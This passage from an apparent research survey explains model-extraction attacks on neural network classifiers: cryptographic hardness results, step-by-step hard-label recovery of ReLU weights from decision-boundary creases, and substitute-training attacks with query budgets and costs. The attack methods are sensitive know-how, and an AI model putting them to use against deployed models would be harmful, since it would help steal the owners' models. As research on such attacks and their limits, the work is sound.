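F(x) = |x₁ − c₁| + |x₂ − c₂| + |x₃ − c₃| + |x₄ − c₄|

and accepts if F is below ½. Each absolute value takes two neurons, so the network has one hidden layer of eight. If the server returns F, four queries are enough. With the code (10, 200, 37, 90), the input (0, 0, 0, 0) returns 337, the sum of the code. Changing the first number to 255 returns 572, and c₁ is (255 + 337 − 572)/2 = 10. One more query each gives the second and third numbers, and subtracting all three from 337 leaves the fourth, 90. If the server returns only "accept" or "reject", the classifier is a needle, and finding the code can take about 4.3 billion queries.

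### Where the assumptions stand in December 2026

No one has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, so the theorems about networks with secret keys rely on unproven assumptions. Two discoveries in late 2026 raised the question of whether those assumptions hold.

In October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. The theorems in this section don't rely on the hypothesis. They assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and 2^o(n) can still grow faster than any polynomial.

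The refutation also doesn't automatically give a faster way to find a secret key. An attacker could write the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs variables for every step of the network's computation as well as for the key. With 10,000 steps for each of 138 labels, it has about 1.4 million variables. Even an algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2^68,000, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. The proof that equivalence testing is NP-hard also still holds, because P versus NP remains open.

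In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on *structured lattices*. These problems include some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, variants of LWE whose numbers follow a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys shorter. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, first wrote that researchers could no longer consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. After the paper came out, he added that the running time is n^O(log n) only when the rank of the lattice stays fixed, and that it grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his qualification.

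The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. The theorem of Chen, Gollakota and colleagues uses ordinary LWE, which is unstructured, so the new attack doesn't affect it. An owner who built a more compact network from Ring-LWE would have less reason to expect it to withstand a quantum computer.

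A large quantum computer would be a greater threat to the other assumptions because it could run Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers and solves the discrete logarithm problem behind DDH in polynomial time.

| Theorem | Hard networks | Assumption | Efficient quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angluin and Kharitonov | Constant-depth threshold circuits | Factoring, RSA or recognizing squares | Yes |
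| Kharitonov | The same, with evenly spread inputs | Factoring, RSA or recognizing squares | Yes |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | ReLU, six hidden layers | DDH | Yes |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | ReLU, some constant depth | LWE | None published |

### Are trained networks hard to copy?

The usual reply to these theorems is that nobody deploys such networks. An owner gets a pseudorandom classifier by writing a secret key into the weights. Training on labeled examples alone can't produce one, because an efficient training procedure that learned to predict a pseudorandom function would itself be a successful attack.

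The same reasoning limits how hard a useful trained network can be to imitate. Suppose an owner trains a classifier that is right on 95 percent of inputs, and an attacker with similar data and computing power trains another that is equally accurate. The two must agree on at least 90 percent of inputs, even if the attacker has made no queries. On a pseudorandom classifier, the attacker's agreement would stay near 50 percent. However, this argument assumes that the attacker has labeled data of its own, and it doesn't show how hard it is to raise agreement from 90 percent to 99.

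Other results also suggest that the hard cases are fragile. Daniely and Granot show that adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to each weight almost always removes the degenerate cases that their attack can't handle. Chen, Klivans and Meka note that earlier attacks find each activation boundary in a constant number of steps on networks that arise in practice, although the same search fails on the narrow bump. Both results are for shallow networks that return numeric outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about deep networks that return labels.

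There is some evidence that a network can be hard to learn without being carefully designed. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and colleagues that, to learn networks with random weights, statistical-query learners need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. Gradient descent is roughly a statistical-query learner. But training moves the weights away from their random initial values, and an attacker who chooses inputs is not limited to statistical queries.

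An owner could also combine the two kinds of network, for example by using a pseudorandom function to pick 1 percent of inputs and reversing the trained network's labels on them. No efficient attacker could predict which labels are reversed, so no copy could noticeably exceed 99 percent agreement. But this would protect only the wrong answers, and honest customers would receive them too.

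## How many queries does it take to recover a ReLU network's weights from its labels?

Labels can be enough to recover the weights of an ordinary trained network, unlike one built around a secret key. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out a ReLU network's weights from the shape of its decision boundary. The attack looks for bends in that boundary instead of the changes in slope that attacks on numeric outputs look for.

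### Where the decision boundary bends

As long as no neuron switches on or off, every logit of a ReLU network is a linear function of the input. The decision boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, so it is flat within such a region. Where the boundary reaches a point at which a neuron switches, that neuron's contribution to the logits appears or disappears, and the boundary bends.

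The decision boundary therefore consists of flat patches. Apart from the rare places where three classes meet, every crease between two patches lies on some neuron's activation boundary. Points on a crease are intersection points, and an attacker can find them from labels alone:

1. Query random inputs until two of them get different labels. Binary-search the line between them for the point where the label changes.
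2. Step away from that point in a random direction and binary-search for the boundary again. The two boundary points give a direction that runs along the patch.
3. Follow this direction, using queries to check that the boundary is still there. The straight path leaves the boundary soon after a crease, and the attacker can then locate the crease.
4. Measure the patch's *normal*, the direction perpendicular to it, on each side of the crease. To do this, change one feature slightly and binary-search for the change in another feature that brings the input back to the boundary. Repeat for every feature.

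For example, if lowering feature 2 by 0.0005 offsets raising feature 1 by 0.001, the second component of the normal is twice the first. For a 784-pixel image, the attack needs about 784 of these searches on each side of every crease.

### From creases to weights

Suppose a network has three input features, so the patches are pieces of planes and the creases are straight lines. One first-layer neuron has weights (1, 2, −2). At a crease on this neuron's activation boundary, the attacker measures the normals of the two adjoining patches as (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, −2). The crease is perpendicular to both normals, so it runs in the direction (2, 0, 1).

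The neuron's activation boundary is a plane containing this line, but infinitely many planes do. At a second crease on the same activation boundary, the attacker measures the normals (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1), so this crease runs in the direction (0, 1, 1). Only one plane contains both lines. Both (1, 2, −2) and (−1, −2, 2) are perpendicular to it, so the attacker has the weights up to scale and sign. Any point on either crease then gives the matching bias, because the weighted sum plus the bias is zero there.

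With 784 features, an activation boundary in the first layer has 783 dimensions and a crease has 782. One crease determines everything about the activation boundary except its angle around the crease, and a second crease from the same neuron determines that angle. The attacker doesn't know in advance which creases belong to the same neuron. But two random lines in three-dimensional space almost never lie in a common plane, so by the same reasoning, two creases that fit a common activation boundary very probably come from the same neuron. Comparing creases takes computing time but no more labels.

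The same method works on deeper layers once the attacker knows the earlier ones. A second-layer neuron's activation boundary bends in input space wherever it crosses a first-layer neuron's boundary, but it is flat in the space of the first layer's outputs. The attacker can therefore map the creases into that space and look for ones that lie on the same hyperplane. The attacker then repeats this for the third layer, and so on.

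Recovering a deeper neuron's weights takes more creases, because neurons in the previous layer can be inactive where a crease is found. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so that crease gives no information about the weight attached to it. If each of 256 neurons in the previous layer were active at a random half of the intersection points, 15 points would reveal all 256 weights with about 99 percent probability.

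### The missing sign

The scale of a neuron's weights doesn't matter, but their overall sign does. A neuron with weights (1, 2, −2) is active on one side of its activation boundary, and one with weights (−1, −2, 2) is active on the other. The attacker can't compute the layer's outputs and continue to the next layer until it knows the right sign for each neuron. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons would take up to 2^256 attempts.

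Carlini and colleagues look for the active side by measuring distances. The attacker starts at a crease and walks along each of the two patches until the decision boundary bends again because a neuron in a later layer has switched. On the active side, the neuron's output changes during the walk and adds to the changes in later layers, so the next bend tends to come sooner than on the inactive side, where the neuron outputs zero.

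This is only a tendency. Carlini and colleagues roughly estimate that the later neurons change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side, and they measured a ratio of about 1.2 in experiments. The attacker therefore repeats the test at many intersection points and takes a majority vote. If the shorter walk is on the active side only 55 percent of the time, about 920 votes give 99 percent confidence.

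### From four neurons to 832

According to Carlini and colleagues, Baum gave an algorithm in 1991 that provably learns networks of up to four neurons in polynomial time from labels on inputs it chooses, with preliminary evidence that it could handle up to 200 neurons. Choosing the inputs makes a large difference. Blum and Rivest proved soon afterwards that deciding whether even a three-neuron network fits a given list of labeled inputs is NP-complete. Their neurons output only a sign, but the problem is otherwise similar.

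*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first attack that recovers the weights of ReLU networks from labels. The attack applies only to networks with a single output and two labels. It measures the decision boundary's normal at many points instead of looking for creases. For each neuron, the attacker needs a point where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the previous layer is active. Labels don't show which neurons are active, so the attacker has to try different assignments of points to neurons and test the resulting networks.

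For n neurons in k hidden layers, this takes on the order of n·2^(n² + n + k) steps. That is about 17 million steps for four neurons in two layers, the largest networks in the experiments, and about 2^4,170 for 64 neurons in four layers.

Chen, Dong and colleagues estimate that their attack needs about d·2^n·log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features, n is the number of neurons and ε here is the precision of the binary searches. The number of queries is exponential in n because the attacker must collect on the order of 2^n boundary points to have a good chance of finding the unusual ones it needs. Carlini and colleagues instead describe the attack as needing a polynomial number of queries and exponential time.

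Carlini and colleagues claim that their attack takes polynomially many queries and polynomial time, for any number of classes. They tested it on a network trained to sort CIFAR-10's small color photographs into ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons, and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the weights, usually to 18 or more bits of precision, and the correct sign of all 832 hidden neurons, though 13 neurons needed a second round of voting.

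This was a test of the attack's parts, with help that a real attacker wouldn't have:

- The program computed the boundary's normals from the network's own weights instead of measuring them with binary searches.
- It skipped the step of sorting creases by neuron. A simple version of that step would compare about a million intersection points pairwise, which would take weeks.
- It attacked each layer with perfect knowledge of the layers before it.
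- The sign tests started from intersection points and normals that the program already had, and read the network's internal state to see which neuron had switched.

With this white-box access, recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. Carlini and colleagues don't give the total number of label queries, and they leave a complete black-box attack to future work.

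They later added a complete attack that uses only labels, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues point out that this network was artificial. It was untrained, the weight vectors within each layer were perpendicular to one another, and its designers had set the biases so that each neuron was active about half the time. These properties make signs much easier to find.

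### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim that the attack is polynomial depends on finding enough creases for every neuron. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the decision boundary, but they consider such cases unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025, presented at CRYPTO 2026) that related cases are common in deep networks.

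Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The networks correctly classified 94.7 percent of test images on MNIST and 84.8 percent on Fashion-MNIST. For every layer, they found the neuron that was least often active on random Gaussian inputs and the one that was least often inactive. The probability that the first neuron was active and the probability that the second was inactive both fell roughly exponentially with depth.

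They then collected a million intersection points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. A neuron's count was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs on which it is active. This is the probability that two random inputs put the neuron in different states, which makes sense because the attacker starts each search from a pair of random inputs. A neuron that is inactive on only one input in a million should therefore be found about 250,000 times less often than one that is active half the time.

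The attacker can safely leave a neuron that is always inactive out of the copy. A *persistent* neuron, which is always or almost always active, is a serious problem. It passes a changing value to the next layer but has almost no creases from which the attacker could find its weights. The attacker is then missing one of the inputs to the next layer, so the creases of a single neuron there no longer lie exactly in one plane, and the best-fitting plane is slightly tilted.

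To measure the tilt, Ito and colleagues left one persistent neuron in the ninth layer unrecovered and then attacked the tenth. With more intersection points, the error shrank at first and then leveled off, so more queries to the next layer don't make up for a missing neuron. The error also carries over into every layer after that. It fell with network width at a rate between 1/width and 1/width^1.5, but an attacker can't change the width of the target network. Ito and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the tilt, which came close to the measured values.

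Whether extraction is polynomial depends on what one assumes about the network. Carlini and colleagues' attack takes polynomial time once it has its intersection points, but finding those points can take exponentially many queries as the depth grows. The evidence for exponential growth comes from measurements on one kind of network, and there is no proof that every attack needs exponentially many queries. An attacker might need fewer queries by searching for inputs that switch a rarely switching neuron instead of using random inputs, but this is hard while the neuron's weights are unknown. No polynomial attack can work on every ReLU network if the cryptographic assumptions behind the networks with secret keys hold.

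### Recovering a neuron through the next layer

Ito and colleagues also propose a way around the problem, called *cross-layer extraction*, which recovers an always-active neuron from the next layer's creases. Such a neuron behaves as if it had no ReLU, so its output is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs and merges into the next layer's weighted sums.

Suppose a persistent neuron outputs g = x₁ + 2x₂ + 5, another neuron that the attacker has already recovered outputs h, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(3h − 2g + 1). Substituting for g turns the weighted sum into

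3h − 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 9.

The next-layer neuron's activation boundary is a plane in the coordinates h, x₁ and x₂, which the attacker can compute. The attacker can therefore use its creases to recover the coefficients 3, −2 and −4 up to a common factor. The last two are in the ratio 1 to 2, as are the persistent neuron's weights. The attacker can't separate the 5 from the other constants, but doesn't need to, because only their sum affects the labels.

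If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker gets only mixtures of their weight vectors. The copy works just as well with as many independent mixtures as there are persistent neurons, provided it applies no ReLU to them. Ito and colleagues tried this on networks of width 64, 128 and 256 whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons. The method recovered the number of persistent neurons and the space spanned by their weight vectors almost exactly, with an error in angle of about 10^−8. Sorting creases by neuron is harder when a layer has several persistent neurons, because any two creases can seem to match, but comparing three or four at a time was enough to tell whether they came from the same neuron.

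The attacker avoids the exponential search by giving up exact functional equivalence. If n neurons are persistent, m are dead, and each leaves its usual state on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy gives the right output on at least a fraction 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. With 100 such neurons and ε = 10^−6, the copy is right on at least 99.99 percent of inputs. This guarantee covers only the distribution on which the attacker judged the neurons to be persistent or dead. A neuron that never changes state on random noise could still do so on photographs. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker recovers everything else without numerical errors, which Ito and colleagues left as an open problem.

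### The first complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026, the same researchers reported an attack on trained networks that uses only labels from start to finish. They tested it on four networks with 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer, two trained on digits and two on clothing. The main obstacle had been the signs. To walk along the boundary, the attacker must tell real bends from measurement errors, avoid stepping over two bends at once, and remeasure the normal after every bend caused by an earlier layer.

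The new method finds the signs from the normals the attacker has already measured, so it needs no extra queries. On a neuron's inactive side, the boundary's normal is a combination of the weight vectors of other neurons in the layer, and on the active side it also contains the neuron's own weights. In the first layer, a single crease is usually enough to find the sign, because the weight vectors of the other 15 neurons span only 15 of 784 dimensions. The attacker checks which of the two normals lies in that span, and that normal comes from the inactive side.

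Deeper layers seldom leave so much room, so the attacker there compares the normals on the two sides of a crease. The normal on the active side tends to line up more strongly with the neuron's weight vector, in one direction or the other. Correcting for weight vectors that point in similar directions makes this difference easier to see in trained networks. Ito and colleagues estimate that about 45 creases per neuron should be enough to tell clearly which side is active.

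A comparison of the two sign methods used a larger digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, and gave both methods exact information about the earlier layers. With 50 creases per neuron, the new method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5, and walking along the boundary got 337. Checking which normals lay in the space of the other neurons then corrected the new method's four errors.

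A complete attack also has to reject candidate neurons that don't exist in the network. Creases from a later layer can fit together as if they belonged to the layer under attack, and so can creases that share a flat piece of decision boundary. To test a suspicious candidate, the attacker predicts where else the decision boundary should bend if the neuron is real, and queries the network there.

Other weights are hard to recover because the earlier neuron they come from is rarely or never active at the inputs where the target neuron switches on or off. The attacker can move along those inputs toward a region where the earlier neuron is active. If no such region exists, cross-layer extraction can recover the missing weight from the next layer.

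The results for the four networks were as follows:

| Training images | Hidden layers | Creases collected | Label queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.3 (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 98.5% |
| Clothing | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.3 (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 100.0% |
| Digits | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.6 (106 billion) | 93 of 96 | 99.9% |
| Clothing | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.6 (106 billion) | 95 of 96 | 99.7% |

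The four neurons the attack missed were either never active or active on at most 1 percent of Gaussian inputs. Ito and colleagues suggest that these neurons and numerical errors may explain the remaining disagreement. But missing neurons can't explain the lowest figure, because the attack recovered all 64 hidden neurons of that network.

The experiments measured agreement on 100,000 Gaussian inputs, which look like noise, so the figures don't show how often the copies agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothes. A neuron that is almost dead on noise may matter more on those pictures. The experiments also don't settle the dispute about persistent neurons, because none of the four networks had any.

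### Where five billion queries go

In all four attacks, collecting creases accounted for more than 99.8 percent of the queries, at about 265,000 queries per crease. For each crease, the attacker measures two normals with 784 components each, which takes about 1,568 binary searches. That is about 170 queries per search if the other steps use few queries. A single binary search to the full precision of 64-bit arithmetic takes about 50.

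For the four-layer networks, the attack uses some 40,000 times the 130,000 queries that a counting argument can show are necessary, for two reasons. First, the counting argument gives about 10 queries per parameter, while the attack uses about 170 for each number it measures, partly because only two labels are likely near the boundary and an answer there supplies at most one bit instead of 3.32. Second, the attack measures 1,568 numbers at each of 20,000 creases, or about 31 million in total, which is about 2,300 for each of the network's 13,546 parameters.

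Most of these measurements are redundant because the attacker can't choose which neuron a crease will belong to. The attacker collects about 310 creases per hidden neuron on average, far more than the two needed to recover a first-layer neuron's weights, but has to keep collecting until the rarest neurons have turned up often enough. If a neuron accounts for one crease in 400, the attacker has to collect about 20,000 creases to get 50 from that neuron.

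Going from four hidden layers to six increases the number of parameters by only 4 percent but multiplies the number of queries by 20. The attack on six layers used nearly 800,000 times as many queries as a counting argument can prove necessary. These figures don't establish how fast the number of queries grows with depth, because the researchers chose 20,000 and 400,000 creases in advance and didn't look for the smallest numbers that would work. They did find that 20,000 might be too few for some neurons in the six-layer networks.

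An attack that needs fewer queries seems possible. In these networks, every normal of the decision boundary is a combination of the first layer's 16 weight vectors. An attacker who recovered the first layer before collecting the remaining creases could in principle find each later normal with about 16 binary searches instead of 784, though measurement errors might reduce the saving. Ito and colleagues say the main task for future work is to collect creases with fewer queries.

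At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries would cost about $530,000 for a four-layer network and $10.6 million for a six-layer one, though anyone with the training images could train a network of this size on a laptop. Attacking the CIFAR-10 network would take about a trillion queries, or $100 million. At about 170 queries per search, a crease with 3,072 features takes about a million queries, and Carlini and colleagues needed on the order of a million intersection points for the deeper layers.

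Computing time was much less of an obstacle for the small networks. Once the attack had found the creases, recovering the weights of the four-layer digit classifier up to sign took 25 seconds, and finding the signs took less than two minutes. For the six-layer digit classifier, recovering the weights up to sign took a little over an hour.

### What the attacks assume

Carlini and colleagues and both papers by Ito and colleagues make the same four assumptions about the target and the interface:

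- **The attacker knows the architecture**, meaning the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.
- **The interface accepts any real numbers as input.** An interface that accepts only ordinary images, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, would stop these binary searches after about eight steps, long before they reached the necessary precision.
- **The server computes with high precision.** Carlini and colleagues note that extra digits shrink rounding errors exponentially at a modest cost in computing time, but the owner decides how many digits the server uses.
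- **Every layer is fully connected and every hidden neuron is a ReLU.** Networks of this kind are poor at recognizing photographs. The CIFAR-10 network classified 52 percent of test images correctly, while Carlini and colleagues cite 99.5 percent for a modern image classifier with a different design.

The attack of Chen, Dong and colleagues also required a single output, and Carlini and colleagues removed that restriction. The two papers by Ito and colleagues keep all four listed assumptions but relax unlisted conditions that the earlier work relied on. Cross-layer extraction drops the requirement that every neuron switch often enough for the attacker to find its creases, and the attack of September 2026 no longer needs white-box help with normals, signs and earlier layers.

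## Why do practical attacks on neural networks not follow the bounds?

In most published attacks on neural networks, the attacker gathers inputs, has the target label them, and trains its own network on the answers rather than trying to recover the target's weights. Researchers call this *substitute training*. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers that describe such attacks on image classifiers.

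These attacks can need fewer labels than the bounds suggest, or more. A thousand labels can be enough to imitate a network with millions of parameters on most natural inputs, but none of the attacks described below reaches 99 percent agreement with the network, even with a million labels.

### Query budgets and results

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked ten-class CIFAR-10 classifiers using only the labels they returned. One target was a ResNet-34, a common type of image network with about 21 million parameters. The copies in the table are ResNet-18s, a smaller version, which started from weights trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs. The attacker queried CIFAR-10's own training photographs, photographs from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes, or pictures made by the public image generator Stable Diffusion.

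*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) attacked a much larger CIFAR-10 classifier, a vision transformer called ViT-L/16 with 303 million parameters, by querying it with 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) describes an attack on a small network that sorts shopping records, each with 600 yes/no fields, into 100 classes. The attacker started with 1,000 real records, made new ones by flipping a few fields at random, and favored queries that its current copy of the network classified with the least confidence.

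| Target | Inputs queried | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 93.6% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 45,000 | 93.6% | 95.3% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 photographs | 45,000 | 93.6% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Generated pictures | 10,000 | 93.6% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet photographs | 5,000 | 97.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
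| Shopping network | Altered records | 10,000 | 65.1% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Shopping network | Altered records | 1,000,000 | 65.1% | 65.1% | 96.2% |

Attackers without real photographs used to need far more queries. Oliynyk and colleagues list earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 that trained a generator from scratch to produce the queries. The most accurate copy reached 87.9 percent accuracy with 8 million queries, while another reached 78.7 percent with 20 million. *DiMEx* (2026) attributes much of the wasted querying to the start of the attack, when the generator's weights are random and it produces pure noise.

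Using a pretrained generator avoids that stage. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), an attack of this kind reached 88.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, while five older methods with the same number of queries stayed between 10.7 and 13.4 percent, close to guessing. The target in that test returned probabilities, so the figures don't carry over to label-only access. Such attacks are called "data-free" because the attacker supplies no photographs, but the public generators they rely on were trained on real images, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their review.

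### How far these results are from the bounds

The ResNet-34's weights take up about 672 million bits at 32 bits each. Each label gives at most about 3.32 bits, so a counting argument can't prove that an exact copy needs more than about 200 million queries. The attacker with 1,000 labels received at most 3,322 bits of information about the target, and the resulting copy still matched the target on 82.5 percent of test photographs.

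The upper bounds are further from what attacks need in practice. By the argument used earlier for the 13,393-parameter network, guaranteeing 82.5 percent agreement takes about 2.4 billion labels on random inputs. At Amazon's 2016 price, those labels would cost $240,000, while the actual attack would have cost ten cents.

That guarantee takes so many queries because it has to hold for every target network of this size, including those that store arbitrary tables of labels in their weights, and for every network the attacker might output. It doesn't give the minimum number of queries needed to steal a network trained to recognize photographs.

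The attack on the shopping network is closer to the theory. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 89,828 parameters, so a counting argument can prove a lower bound of at most about 430,000 queries. The attack used a million queries to reach 96.2 percent agreement. The two figures measure different things, since the bound is for an exact copy. But this attacker had only a small set of real records and no pretrained network, and needed far more queries than attackers who had more real data and a pretrained network.

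### Agreement only where real inputs fall

Attackers who train a substitute aim for agreement on natural inputs, not functional equivalence, and their copies can match the original poorly on other inputs. One copy that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on 45,000 generated pictures agreed with the ResNet-34 on 92.9 percent of further generated pictures but 77.3 percent of real photographs. An attacker with no real photographs to test on would have overestimated how well the copy worked.

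*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) explains the gap between the bounds and practical attacks with a linear classifier on two features, whose boundary is the line y = αx. Real inputs have x between 20 and 80. If the boundary is straight everywhere, the attacker has to estimate only α. If the owner bends it once on each side of that range, an attacker who doesn't know where real inputs fall has to estimate five numbers, and more bends would add to that. An attacker who knows the range still needs only α. The owner can therefore make the classifier harder to copy exactly without changing the answers customers see, but this doesn't protect the part of the classifier that customers use.

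Natural queries also get past the input filters that hinder attacks on some linear classifiers, because a server can't refuse ordinary photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues tried two defenses that falsified about 1 percent of labels, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1 percent.

### What the attacker already knows

The bounds assume that the attacker starts out knowing only the hypothesis class and learns everything else about the target from queries. Attackers who train a substitute model start out knowing much more. For example, someone who knows that the target distinguishes cats from trucks can rule out nearly all possible settings of 21 million weights.

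Pretrained weights are one source of this knowledge. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a copy that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch agreed with the ResNet-34 on 51.0 percent of test photographs, compared with 82.5 percent for the pretrained ResNet-18. The copy trained from scratch needed between 10,000 and 20,000 queries to reach 82.5 percent. It also had a different architecture from the pretrained copy, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap. With 45,000 queries, the two copies differed by only 2 percentage points, because by then the labels supplied most of what pretraining had.

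Raj and Varma's attack shows most directly how pretraining shrinks the hypothesis class. The owner had taken a public ViT-L/16 and trained only its last layer, which turns 1,024 features into ten scores, so only about 10,000 of the 303 million parameters were secret. The attacker could compute the features with the same public network and had to copy only a linear classifier. Raj and Varma's plots show that these features already separate CIFAR-10's classes into distinct clusters. Many linear boundaries pass between the clusters, and they all give nearly the same labels.

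The advantage is smaller on tasks with more classes. With the same 5,000 queries, agreement was 60.5 percent for a ViT-L/16 that recognized 67 kinds of indoor scene and 62.9 percent for one that recognized 256 kinds of object.

Unlabeled data can also replace queries. In an older experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all of CIFAR-10's training images but only 250 answers from the target. Ordinary training on those answers gave 53.6 percent agreement with the target. MixMatch, which also trains on the attacker's own guesses for the images it did not query, gave 88.8 percent. With 4,000 answers, ordinary training gave 87.4 percent and MixMatch gave 94.0 percent. The target returned probabilities, so agreement might be lower if it returned only labels.

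### The target as a labeling service

Shafran and colleagues designed their experiments to find out what the target contributes when the attacker's own data accounts for so much of an attack's success. They describe an attacker by its supply of inputs from the same distribution as the target's training data, its supply of other inputs, and its rule for choosing among them. Earlier papers had often changed all three at once, which made it hard to tell why one attack beat another.

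The main targets were a CIFAR-10 image classifier and a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a task called MNLI. The baseline attacker queried only a random part of the target's own training set. Other attackers added inputs from elsewhere until they had as many queries as that training set had examples. They added random noise or photographs from other datasets for images, and random letters, random words or Wikipedia sentences for text. Another attack on the image classifier used 20 million synthetic queries. Except where noted below, the targets returned a probability for every class.

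With 10 percent of the training data, the baseline attacker's copy was 79.2 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. With half of the data, it reached 92.1 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for the target. On MNLI, the corresponding copies scored 77.9 and 81.9 percent, and the target scored 83.6 percent.

Outside inputs helped mainly when the attacker had few real ones. They improved the CIFAR-10 copy by up to 50 percent when the attacker had 1 percent of the training data, but by at most 1.4 percent when the attacker had half of it.

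Shafran and colleagues then tested whether outside inputs help only because a network's behavior on them resembles its behavior on real ones. They altered the target to answer from a second, made-up classifier whenever it wasn't confident about an input. The attacker couldn't easily recognize the false answers, because they were consistent and similar inputs tended to get the same one. Accuracy fell to about the baseline attacker's level or below, and attackers with little real data lost the most. The effect was weaker for MNLI when the extra queries contained real words or sentences, which resemble the target's usual inputs.

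Against such a target, an attacker without real data would have to find natural inputs by chance. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has about a one in ten million chance of counting as natural for CIFAR-10, so the attacker would have to try about ten million images on average to find one. However, when used as a defense, the alteration also gives false answers to honest customers if the network is unsure about their inputs.

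In the last experiment, the baseline attacker trained three copies on the same data, using the target's probabilities for one, only the target's labels for another, and the dataset's true labels for the third. The copies were about equally accurate, and with 30 percent of the data they also learned at about the same speed. Shafran and colleagues conclude that for an attacker with enough real data, the target is mainly a labeling service.

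This result follows partly from the experiment's design. A network usually classifies nearly all of its own training images correctly, so the target's labels would have been almost the same as the true labels. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than agreement with the target, so it doesn't show how well a copy trained on true labels would reproduce the target's mistakes.

A target can help the attacker more when it has learned from much more data than the attacker owns. Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 ImageNet photographs to query a classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. A copy trained on the classifier's answers was 1.9 percent more accurate than one trained on ImageNet's own labels. This target also returned scores.

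Shafran and colleagues also argue that stealing a model is often no cheaper than paying people to label the training data. They estimate that human labels for CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400, so an attack with 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the price of a query. At Amazon's 2016 price, 20 million queries would cost $2,000, so the attacker would save little or nothing. But labels for 3,000 images would cost 30 cents from the target and $120 from human labelers at 4 cents each. Even a target that returns only labels can therefore be worth querying, especially in fields like medicine, where labels are expensive.

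### Trained networks are not the hardest ones

The bounds for neural networks grow with the number of parameters, but in Raj and Varma's experiments the largest target, a ViT-L/16, was the easiest to copy. The same 5,000 queries gave 94.3 percent agreement with the ViT-L/16 and 73.2 percent with a ResNet-18 that had 11 million parameters.

The owner of each network had trained only its last layer, and the ResNet-18 classified 80.7 percent of photographs correctly, compared with 97.6 percent for the ViT-L/16. This gap in accuracy seems to explain much of the difference in how closely the copies agreed with their targets. When Raj and Varma trained every layer of a ResNet-34 target, its accuracy rose from 82.0 to 97.4 percent, and the copy's agreement with it rose from 77.9 to 94.0 percent. That agreement was higher than for a fully trained ViT-B/16, a transformer with four times as many parameters.

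An accurate target is easier to copy because the attacker can predict most of its labels by learning the task. Oliynyk and colleagues trained ResNet-34 copies of the ResNet-34 target on 45,000 labels. The copies gave the same label as the target on 98.4 percent of the photographs it classified correctly, but on only 21.1 percent of those it got wrong.

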